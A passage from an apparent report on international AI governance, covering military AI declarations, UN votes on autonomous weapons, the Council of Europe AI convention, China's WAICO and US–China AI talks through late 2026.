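China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul is hard to explain from the text. The document included a line on human control over nuclear weapons, but Xi Jinping agreed to a similar principle with Biden two months later. Beijing may have objected less to the content than to endorsing it at a summit hosted by an American ally.

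Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending in A Coruña accepted 20 principles. These included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Governments would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". The opening paragraph of the text (REAIM, 2026) says that military AI can help protect civilians and keep personnel out of danger. Almost all of this resembles what the United States itself wrote in 2023.

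Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have published its reasons for refusing. The Trump administration disliked international rules on AI, but two weeks later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was just as loose. It may have refused the military declaration because of its subject, or because Spain was the host and Trump had quarrelled openly with it over its defence spending. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some other countries hesitate too.

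The list of endorsers gives this some support. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 24 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are missing. But Ukraine, which needs American help at least as much, did endorse. The drop from more than 60 endorsers to 45 cannot be due to China, which had already declined to endorse in Seoul. The loss of American support probably contributed to the drop. RSIS (2026) considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

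### Votes at the United Nations

The UN has dealt with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, separately from military AI in general. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss them in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one party can block a treaty. The General Assembly in New York also discusses them but votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, though a resolution cannot oblige any state to disarm.

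The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding each year. The votes below are from the full Assembly, except the 2026 vote, which is from its disarmament committee (the First Committee).

| Year | Main provision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
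| 2025 | Completing the elements of an agreement in Geneva, with a view to negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026 (committee) | Negotiating rules | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Russia opposed the resolution from the start. The United Nations recorded a 2023 committee vote of 164 to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against and China and Israel among those abstaining. The United States supported that resolution and was not among the three opponents in 2024. By October 2026, the United States had joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting no, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China abstained again.

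Trump had replaced Biden by the time the American vote changed, but the text of the resolution had changed too. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported, while Biden was still president, that the 2024 version did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", had vigorously opposed that. Biden's diplomats could vote for the resolution after keeping negotiations out of it. The October 2026 version called for negotiations, so they might have opposed it too.

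The resolutions on military AI in general are better evidence of a change between administrations, because they remained mild. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, sponsored them. The United States voted in favour in 2024 and against in 2025, although the 2025 resolution provided for nothing stronger than an informal exchange of views in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted that resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

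The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading to centralised control over the technology and over American soldiers. It also said Washington welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN, but three months later the United States refused the A Coruña text, which was outside the UN. The choice of forum was therefore not the only obstacle. American diplomats also stayed away from the informal exchange in June 2026 (Klare, 2026).

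In December 2025, the Assembly passed another resolution, on AI in nuclear command systems, by a narrower margin of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded that humans keep control of those systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the United States among the opponents, although it had asked other states to accept a very similar principle in its first draft of the Political Declaration.

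### Why the military powers resist a treaty

Before the CCW's November 2026 review conference in Geneva, the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules at once. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) estimated that about 100 states wanted binding rules. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported a figure of 130 from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted about a dozen opponents.

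Russia delayed the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The conference eventually gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The mandate is shorter than Washington wanted, but any party can still block a treaty in 2028.

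The simplest reason for the resistance is that these states are developing the weapons and want to use them. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes Russia, the United States and other leading developers as wanting fewer restrictions. Russia is also fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones.

Relative gains give the United States a second reason to refuse a ban. Suppose a ban would be worth 10 to the United States and 10 to a rival, because it would reduce the risk of accidents and unintended escalation. The United States would also lose 6 in military advantage and the rival 2, because the American programme is further ahead. The net gains are 4 and 8. In Grieco's formula, the ban is worth 4 − 4k to the United States, where k is its sensitivity to the gap, so it refuses if k is above 1. If the rival could cheat without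 detection, it would also keep the 2 it would otherwise lose. Even if both sides still gained 10 from the reduced risk, the gap would grow to 6 and the United States would refuse at any k above two-thirds.

Cheating would be easy because a drone with a human operator and a drone that picks its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and explosive, and an army could convert one to the other by changing the software. Inspectors could examine every drone in a warehouse without learning how they would behave in a war.

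This argument would hold even if the United States were not ahead. If Russia had the better weapons, it would lose more from a ban and have the stronger reason to refuse, and under the consensus rule one refusal is enough to block it. A non-binding declaration, like the civilian summit texts, does not make the leading state lose more than the others.

China's position is more ambiguous. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that Beijing says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are right. This lets China side with the majority in principle without accepting any limits now, and leaves the United States and Russia to take the blame for blocking a treaty.

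Military strength alone does not explain which states resist. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, yet they were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Belarus and Burundi resisted, though neither is a great power. States that are fighting, or expect to fight soon, seem more likely to resist than states that only have capable armies. In Verdier's terms, an intense rivalry raises the cost of compliance.

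The supporters could also make a treaty without the opponents. Governments frustrated with the consensus rule did this for landmines in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind its members, but many of them may see little point in giving up a weapon that the largest armies would keep.

### An American text and a shared refusal

The Political Declaration fits well with the broad hegemonic explanation of who sought which form. Washington based the rules on its own policies, so complying required almost no change, and then invited others to adopt them, much as Gilpin's hegemon would. The declaration fits the narrower claim about containment less well. It denied nothing to China, and an open text with no penalties is a poor way to restrain a partner. It probably served to keep American forces free of stricter rules while showing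 that the United States took the subject seriously.

The comparison between similar partners does not help here, because every endorser got the same terms. In the chip deals, Washington needed different things from Singapore and the UAE. On military AI, it needed only endorsement and some officials' time from both Bahrain and Canada.

At A Coruña, governments again chose a non-binding text with general principles, but without the United States, fewer of them endorsed it. American sponsorship therefore seems to affect how many governments join more than it affects the form of the agreement.

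The structural explanation accounts best for the continued absence of a treaty. Russia, the United States and China have very different governments, and none has agreed to negotiate binding limits now. The United States held this position under both Biden and Trump. Structure does not explain why Washington endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 and refused a similar one in 2026, or why it reversed its vote on military AI within a year. The distribution of military power had hardly changed, but the United States had a new president, and his diplomats cited his administration's policy when they explained the vote.

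### Whether the declaration is still active

A government can end its part in a non-binding declaration without withdrawing, by ceasing to call meetings and recruit endorsers and letting the working groups lapse. A withdrawal happens on a specific date and prompts questions from allies and Congress, whereas inactivity may go unnoticed for years. Either can leave the other members with no one to exchange methods with, but after inactivity they may not know whether the arrangement has ended or paused.

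The United States does not appear to have withdrawn from the Political Declaration, but it is unclear whether the plenary meetings and working groups have continued under Trump. In explaining their 2025 vote, American diplomats praised their country's record on military AI and cited its policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, but they did not mention the declaration, the obvious example of cooperation outside the UN. This is a small sign of neglect, though they may have wanted to avoid praising a Biden initiative. Minutes of a recent plenary, a working group's report or a new endorsement would be much better evidence either way.

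The obligations could also outlast the meetings. Much of what the United States agreed to in the declaration was already American military policy, so the armed forces might go on testing and reviewing their systems even if the State Department stopped paying attention to the declaration. The other chairs could keep the groups going, as Britain did when it became coordinator of the network of safety institutes. Their task would be harder than Britain's, because armies seldom show each other how their weapons work, whereas the safety institutes could test models that companies had already released.

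## The Council of Europe treaty and the UN and Chinese initiatives

The American declaration on military AI has general rules but no legal force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is meant to have both, and the United States neither proposed it nor had a vote on its text. The UN General Assembly and China have since created their own multilateral bodies. If American needs determined the form of all AI agreements, such arrangements should be rare or fail quickly.

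### What the treaty requires

When the Council of Europe began work on AI in 2019, countries outside Europe had already joined its treaties on cybercrime and data protection. Its 46 members negotiated the AI treaty with the EU and eleven observer states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. They finished in March 2024 and opened the treaty for signature that September.

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights. Each party must also ensure transparency, make someone answerable for harm, and try to stop AI from undermining its courts, democratic institutions and public debate. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, adds that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions.

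The requirement to "adopt or maintain" measures is easy to meet. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that existing laws may be enough, that guidance and other non-binding measures can count, and that the treaty creates no new human rights. A country with good laws on discrimination and data protection might comply without passing new ones.

The treaty also covers some activities much more fully than others.

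| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the whole treaty |
| AI used by other companies | Address the risks, by applying the treaty's principles or by "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Nothing under the treaty, on the understanding that other international law still applies |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Almost nothing, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
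| National defence | Nothing |

Each party must declare how it will deal with companies and can amend the declaration at any time. The two declarations recorded in the Dutch government's treaty log, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, differ widely. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through its AI Act, a detailed regulation with fines. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

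The convention is multilateral by Ruggie's standard because the same principles apply to every party. But each government can decide how to apply them to companies, which makes them less general than they appear. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the lack of clarity about companies, given how much AI the private sector develops and deploys. It also calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption".

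### Who weakened the text

Hoxtell's history of the negotiations, based partly on seven anonymous interviews, supports blaming the United States for the gap concerning companies but not for the one concerning national security.

The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and allow governments to exempt them. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. The Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies, but Congress had not authorised it to regulate other companies' AI. Under the Commission's plan, the United States would have had to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the United States, and their position largely prevailed. The Commission did preserve a requirement that governments address risks from private companies and declare how they will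 do so.

The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, and the Commission refused. EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

Hoxtell reports, citing a civil society representative, that the Americans thought this coverage would keep out countries such as China, which would never accept it. Because the source was not an American official, this is weak evidence of a containment need. The reasoning is also weak, because a new state can join only with unanimous approval, according to LexBlog, so one objection would be enough to exclude China. A government participant did confirm a broader American reason, that states which respect human rights should not use national security as an excuse for exceptions. A member of the negotiating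 committee's bureau also said that the Biden administration saw the treaty as a possible tool in its contest with rivals such as China.

Germany, France, Spain and several other European governments willingly did some of the weakening, because they preferred a softer treaty with many members to a strict one with few. They gave up little, since the AI Act would bind companies in their own markets whatever the treaty required. Companies do not seem to have worried much about the result, as far fewer of their representatives came to the plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft. Civil society organizations could attend those meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

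The United States had a good deal of influence without a vote because the Europeans wanted its signature. Biden's government signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. But Hoxtell thinks ratification under Trump is highly unlikely, so the Europeans may have made concessions for a member they won't get. Similarly, the United States helped to shape the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but never ratified it.

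### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are countries outside Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The remaining signatory is the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 members.

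Ten of the 21 signatories signed after Trump returned to office. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Canada and Japan as signing on 11 February 2025. The Paris summit ended that same day without an American signature. Washington's loss of interest evidently did not stop other governments from signing.

Ratification has been slower. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but it is not a member of the Council of Europe. In late September it was still the only party to have ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, so the three members will probably have to come from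 the other fifteen.

Portfolio discusses an explanation by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but for now it mostly lets governments express support for a cause. Governments get credit when they sign and face the detailed work only if they ratify. Signing has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it has yet to ratify. The article suggests that governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would meet once the treaty took effect. The conference could not punish anyone, but it could develop shared expectations that limited their choices and not those of their competitors.

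That last worry resembles the concern with relative gains, but the delay is still too short to prove much. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which also needed five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006. If the AI treaty has still not taken effect in 2028, Jimoh's account will look much stronger.

### Two resolutions and a panel at the United Nations

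At the UN, the United States and China began by supporting each other's resolutions. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which more than 120 states co-sponsored, including China. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build their capacity in AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and both dealt only with civilian AI.

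The American resolution asked states to avoid AI systems that they could not operate in line with human rights law. Natorski quotes its warning about the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI. The Chinese resolution concentrated on training, infrastructure and access for developing countries, and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. China could read that phrase as a criticism of American export controls, but Washington could still support the resolution because it did not oblige anyone to sell chips.

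In September 2024, while Biden was president, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two from any country, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year it summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss the panel's work and exchange experience.

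The consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the panel. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Kratsios had similarly rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council five months earlier.

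This is hard to defend as a description of the panel, which may only summarise research and has no power to control anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what the panel could lead to. An international scientific panel on climate change published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on binding emission limits seven years later. An administration that opposes binding rules on AI may reasonably prefer to object at the start.

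The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's annual AI for Good summit, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a common text. This makes deadlock less likely, but it also means a successful meeting creates no obligations.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

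China has gone further and founded an organisation. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and his government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

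The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among them, together with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not specify any duty that a member could break.

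WAICO was still at an early stage in late 2026. Such organisations normally start work once enough founders have ratified the agreement. It is unclear whether enough have, or whether any other country has joined since July.

Guterres attended the signing and praised the organisation. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and argues that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. His support makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a Chinese bloc, though he had an interest in welcoming a government that wanted the UN to have a role.

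China offered benefits as well as principles. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. He also objected to overly broad uses of national security in AI, a complaint that fits American chip controls. At the same conference, Huawei displayed a system that links many of its own chips for large data centres. WAICO might eventually help Chinese companies find customers, as the American AI Exports Program is meant to do for American ones, and the training places are an inexpensive first step.

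Two of the founders, Brazil and Indonesia, were also among the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security named in November 2026 as likely routes for smuggling chips to China. We should not read much into this, since Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, was also one of the five.

### Agreements without American leadership

The third test covers arrangements that the United States is absent from or opposes. Under the hegemonic explanation, few of them should last unless another strong state backs them. The structural explanation implies that they will take the usual forms and that rivalry between states will show in which ones stay out.

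Each of the three initiatives tests this under different conditions.

| Arrangement | American role | Who supplied it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Negotiated and signed, unlikely to ratify | The EU and the Council of Europe | 21 signatories, one ratification in late September |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Accepted the idea in 2024, voted against the panel's members in 2026 | The General Assembly | Panel appointed, first Dialogue held |
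| WAICO | None | China | 29 founding signatories |

The convention is a poor test of what happens when the United States is absent, because the United States took part in the negotiations and obtained the clause on companies that it wanted. It shows that Washington could weaken a multilateral agreement without changing its form. No party proposed replacing the treaty with separate deals, which would have made little sense. Thompson and Verdier's account of why human rights treaties are broad and shallow explains this better than either main explanation, and it applies whoever leads the negotiations.

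The UN panel is a better test of the hegemonic explanation. The United States and one other country voted against the panel's membership, and it went ahead anyway. This counts against any version of the explanation in which multilateral arrangements need American support. It counts less against Kindleberger's version, because a panel of 40 part-time scientists costs little, as do the institutes' shared testing methods.

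WAICO fits the exception for a second strong state. China hopes to gain influence and perhaps customers, so it has paid to set the organisation up, much as Kindleberger's hegemon would. But the exception weakens the theory, because if any strong state can lead, the claim that American needs determine the form applies only to American agreements.

The structural prediction does only a little better. Rivalry is visible in who stays out, since China did not take part in the convention and the United States is outside WAICO. But these initiatives are all multilateral, while elsewhere the United States has mostly used unilateral rules, tailored deals and clubs.

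The reason may be that neither the Council of Europe nor the UN has anything scarce to withhold. A government that controls chips can offer each buyer different terms, but an organisation that offers only principles has to offer everyone the same ones. China's behaviour supports this explanation. It imposed unilateral licences on rare earths, which other countries need, but chose a multilateral organisation for training and principles, which it could not threaten to withhold. The United States likewise controlled chips unilaterally but invited all countries to endorse its declaration on military AI. A sponsor's control over the goods an agreement covers seems to predict the agreement's form better than the sponsor's identity or rank.

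### Whether any of them limits frontier AI

These arrangements would matter more if they could change what the leading developers do. Suppose an American company is training a model more capable than any before it. The convention does not apply, because the United States has not ratified it and it is not in force. Even if it were ratified and in force, its exemption for research would cover most of the training. Once the company released the model, the US government could meet its duty through "other appropriate measures", which might be the laws it already has. The convention would fully apply only when a public authority, or a company acting for one, used the model to make decisions such as who receives welfare benefits. It would not require anything of an intelligence agency that used the model for national security.

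A Chinese company would be at least as free. China has not signed the convention, and WAICO's published aims do not include a limit on any model. General Assembly resolutions cannot bind either government.

Europe is different because of the EU's AI Act, and the multilateral Council of Europe treaty that Europe leads adds little to it. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers who sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever the developers are based. The EU adopted this rule unilaterally, and it works because companies want access to a large market, just as American chip rules work because companies want the chips.

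There are two fair objections to treating this as a failure, though neither explains why the states that could build frontier AI would accept limits on it. First, the convention was meant to protect people from the misuse of AI, and a court or welfare office can do a great deal of harm with an ordinary model. Second, weak treaties sometimes grow. The convention allows for further agreements on specific issues, and the cybercrime convention acquired members far outside Europe over two decades. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* concludes that UN efforts may not produce a binding treaty, and compares them with the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

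### A regime complex

Some scholars think it is a mistake to expect one main agreement on AI. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that governments would produce a regime complex, which they define as "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements" with different members, functions and principles. No institution in a regime complex has authority over the others. The regime complex for climate change includes treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, small groups of large emitters and networks of cities.

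They gave three reasons to expect this in AI and thought the approach suited the problem. First, scientific advice, common standards, wider access and collective security are different tasks that may need different institutions. Second, separate institutions can have different members, so a few capable states can work on one task while every country takes part in another. Third, governments can begin with non-binding texts instead of waiting for a treaty that may be impossible to negotiate.

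They also warned that the parts may overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and that a government unhappy with one body can turn to another or create its own. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe but had not signed the Council's AI treaty when it signed the WAICO agreement, though it may simply want good relations with both sides. Hoxtell notes a related danger, that states that dislike a strong regional treaty may seek a weaker one at the UN, as happened with cybercrime.

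The overlap is also very uneven. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that seven countries, all in the G7, took part in all seven of the non-UN international initiatives it examined, while 118 countries took part in none. Natorski describes this as a paradox of many frameworks and too little participation. The low participation also helps explain why China recruited so many founding members for WAICO in Africa and Asia, where many governments had no seat in any other initiative.

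Neither main explanation accounts well for this pattern. Under the structural explanation, two great powers might each organise a bloc. WAICO and Pax Silica look something like that, but the UN panel and the European treaty belong to neither. Waltz would hardly have expected the only binding text to come from Europe, which isn't one of the two great powers in AI.

*The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, gives a hegemonic explanation for fragmentation. Powerful states benefit from a fragmented legal order because they can choose the forum that suits them and leave when it stops doing so, while weaker states struggle to combine across many separate bodies. American behaviour in AI fits this quite well. Under Trump the United States has kept its seat in the network of testing institutes, where its own methods are influential, and rejected the UN panel, where it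 can be outvoted. But this does not show that the United States caused the fragmentation, since it did not create most of the bodies.

A more ordinary reason for the large number of AI bodies is that many international organisations already existed when AI became important. Natorski finds that they added AI to their agendas while governments also set up new forums devoted to it alone. The Council of Europe wrote a human rights treaty because it works on human rights, just as the International Telecommunication Union, which works on technology, held a technology summit. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued similarly about climate change in 2011, saying that states build several partial institutions instead of one complete one when their interests diverge and the problem is uncertain. On this view, the number of AI bodies depends mostly on how many organisations and host governments wanted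 to be involved. American opposition and Chinese secrecy do not explain that number, though they may explain why none of the bodies has authority over frontier models.

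## Talks and understandings between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and the two governments have discussed AI directly since 2024, outside the summits and the UN. By early December 2026 these talks had produced a written principle on nuclear weapons, a dialogue that had met at least once, and a promise to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also described an understanding on military decisions, but China has not confirmed it.

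### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. In separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each side intended to continue what the other had complained about, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

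In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* treats it as the forerunner of the 2026 understanding. The commitment was easy to accept because it needed no inspections and neither government is known to have planned to leave that decision to a machine. But a joint position on anything nuclear was unusual, because China had suspended arms control talks with Washington that July over weapons sales to Taiwan.

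Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The summit mattered for AI mainly because the talks resumed in September within the wider trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". CCTV News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue in New York, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

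The AI talks had thus moved from diplomats to economic officials of much higher rank. Bessent and He already met regularly and could offer a concession on tariffs or minerals in return for one on AI. But the AI talks may now depend on the trade truce, which expires in January.

At the Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel. On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York about what should come next. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about how much the two countries' interests differed.

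Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

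### How the two accounts differ

The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point consensus the next day. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* report the Chinese side. After Shenzhen, neither government published a text describing a new mechanism on AI, so the November entries below rely on officials' statements and China's summary of the meeting.

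| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries will hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| Next meeting (September) | By November | In November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Will set one up for AI-related incidents |
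| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must always take part, and AI may not act alone in major operations | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general (November) | Human judgment should stay in command | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |
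| International rules | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The UN should have the central role |

The September texts give the same account of the dialogue and the channel but differ on what to call the technology. The White House reported an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", whereas the Chinese ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and that all parties could keep discussing the question. Two days later, according to Xinhua's report of his press conference, the ministry's spokesman was still referring to artificial intelligence. The difference has no practical importance, but it is useful evidence about how far to trust a one-sided account, because the American government had presented China's politeness as consent.

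It may have done the same in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's version beside Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's remark could cover weapons, but it was a very general proposal. The two leaders may also have discussed military decisions in more detail than Beijing wanted to publish. At present, Bessent's account is good evidence of what Washington wanted to announce but weaker evidence of what Xi accepted.

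The understanding is vague even as Bessent described it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm every strike. Under the first rule, an officer could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose a hundred targets in the afternoon. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

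The United States gave up very little. Its policy on autonomous weapons already requires human judgment over the use of force, and Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Yet eleven months earlier, in December 2025, the United States had voted against a UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, a narrower and more familiar principle. The administration seems to accept such a principle more readily in an understanding with Xi than in a General Assembly resolution, so it probably objected to the resolution's form at least as much as to its content.

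### What has happened since

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day, or what would count as a meeting. China treats the September session in New York as the first dialogue, and the White House also referred to the "next" exchange, but Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports Bessent as announcing a new dialogue in November. He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance it. Officials could therefore claim to have kept to the November deadline even if the specialists never met.

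It is equally unclear whether the incident channel works. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the governments had not specified which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found the same gaps. Bessent had said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, but no public statement named who would answer or described what would happen after an alert.

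Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct line between Washington and Moscow that opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That line also came without rules about when to use it. A closer model is the agreement that the two superpowers signed in September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It required each to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of missile launches towards the other's territory. The AI channel has no comparable definition of what must be reported, though the superpowers agreed on theirs only eight years after their line opened.

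A channel may also fail when relations are bad, which is when it matters most. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the governments agreed to restore it, but they rarely used it. A separate group of American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication. This group is the obvious place to define human involvement in military decisions, but the Pentagon did not mention AI in the details it gave.

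As of early December, the G20 summit in Miami had not yet taken place. AsiaOne expected Trump and Xi to use it to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. If they are right, the summit will be the occasion for a bilateral negotiation in which the other members have no part.

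### Why inspection is the main obstacle to limits

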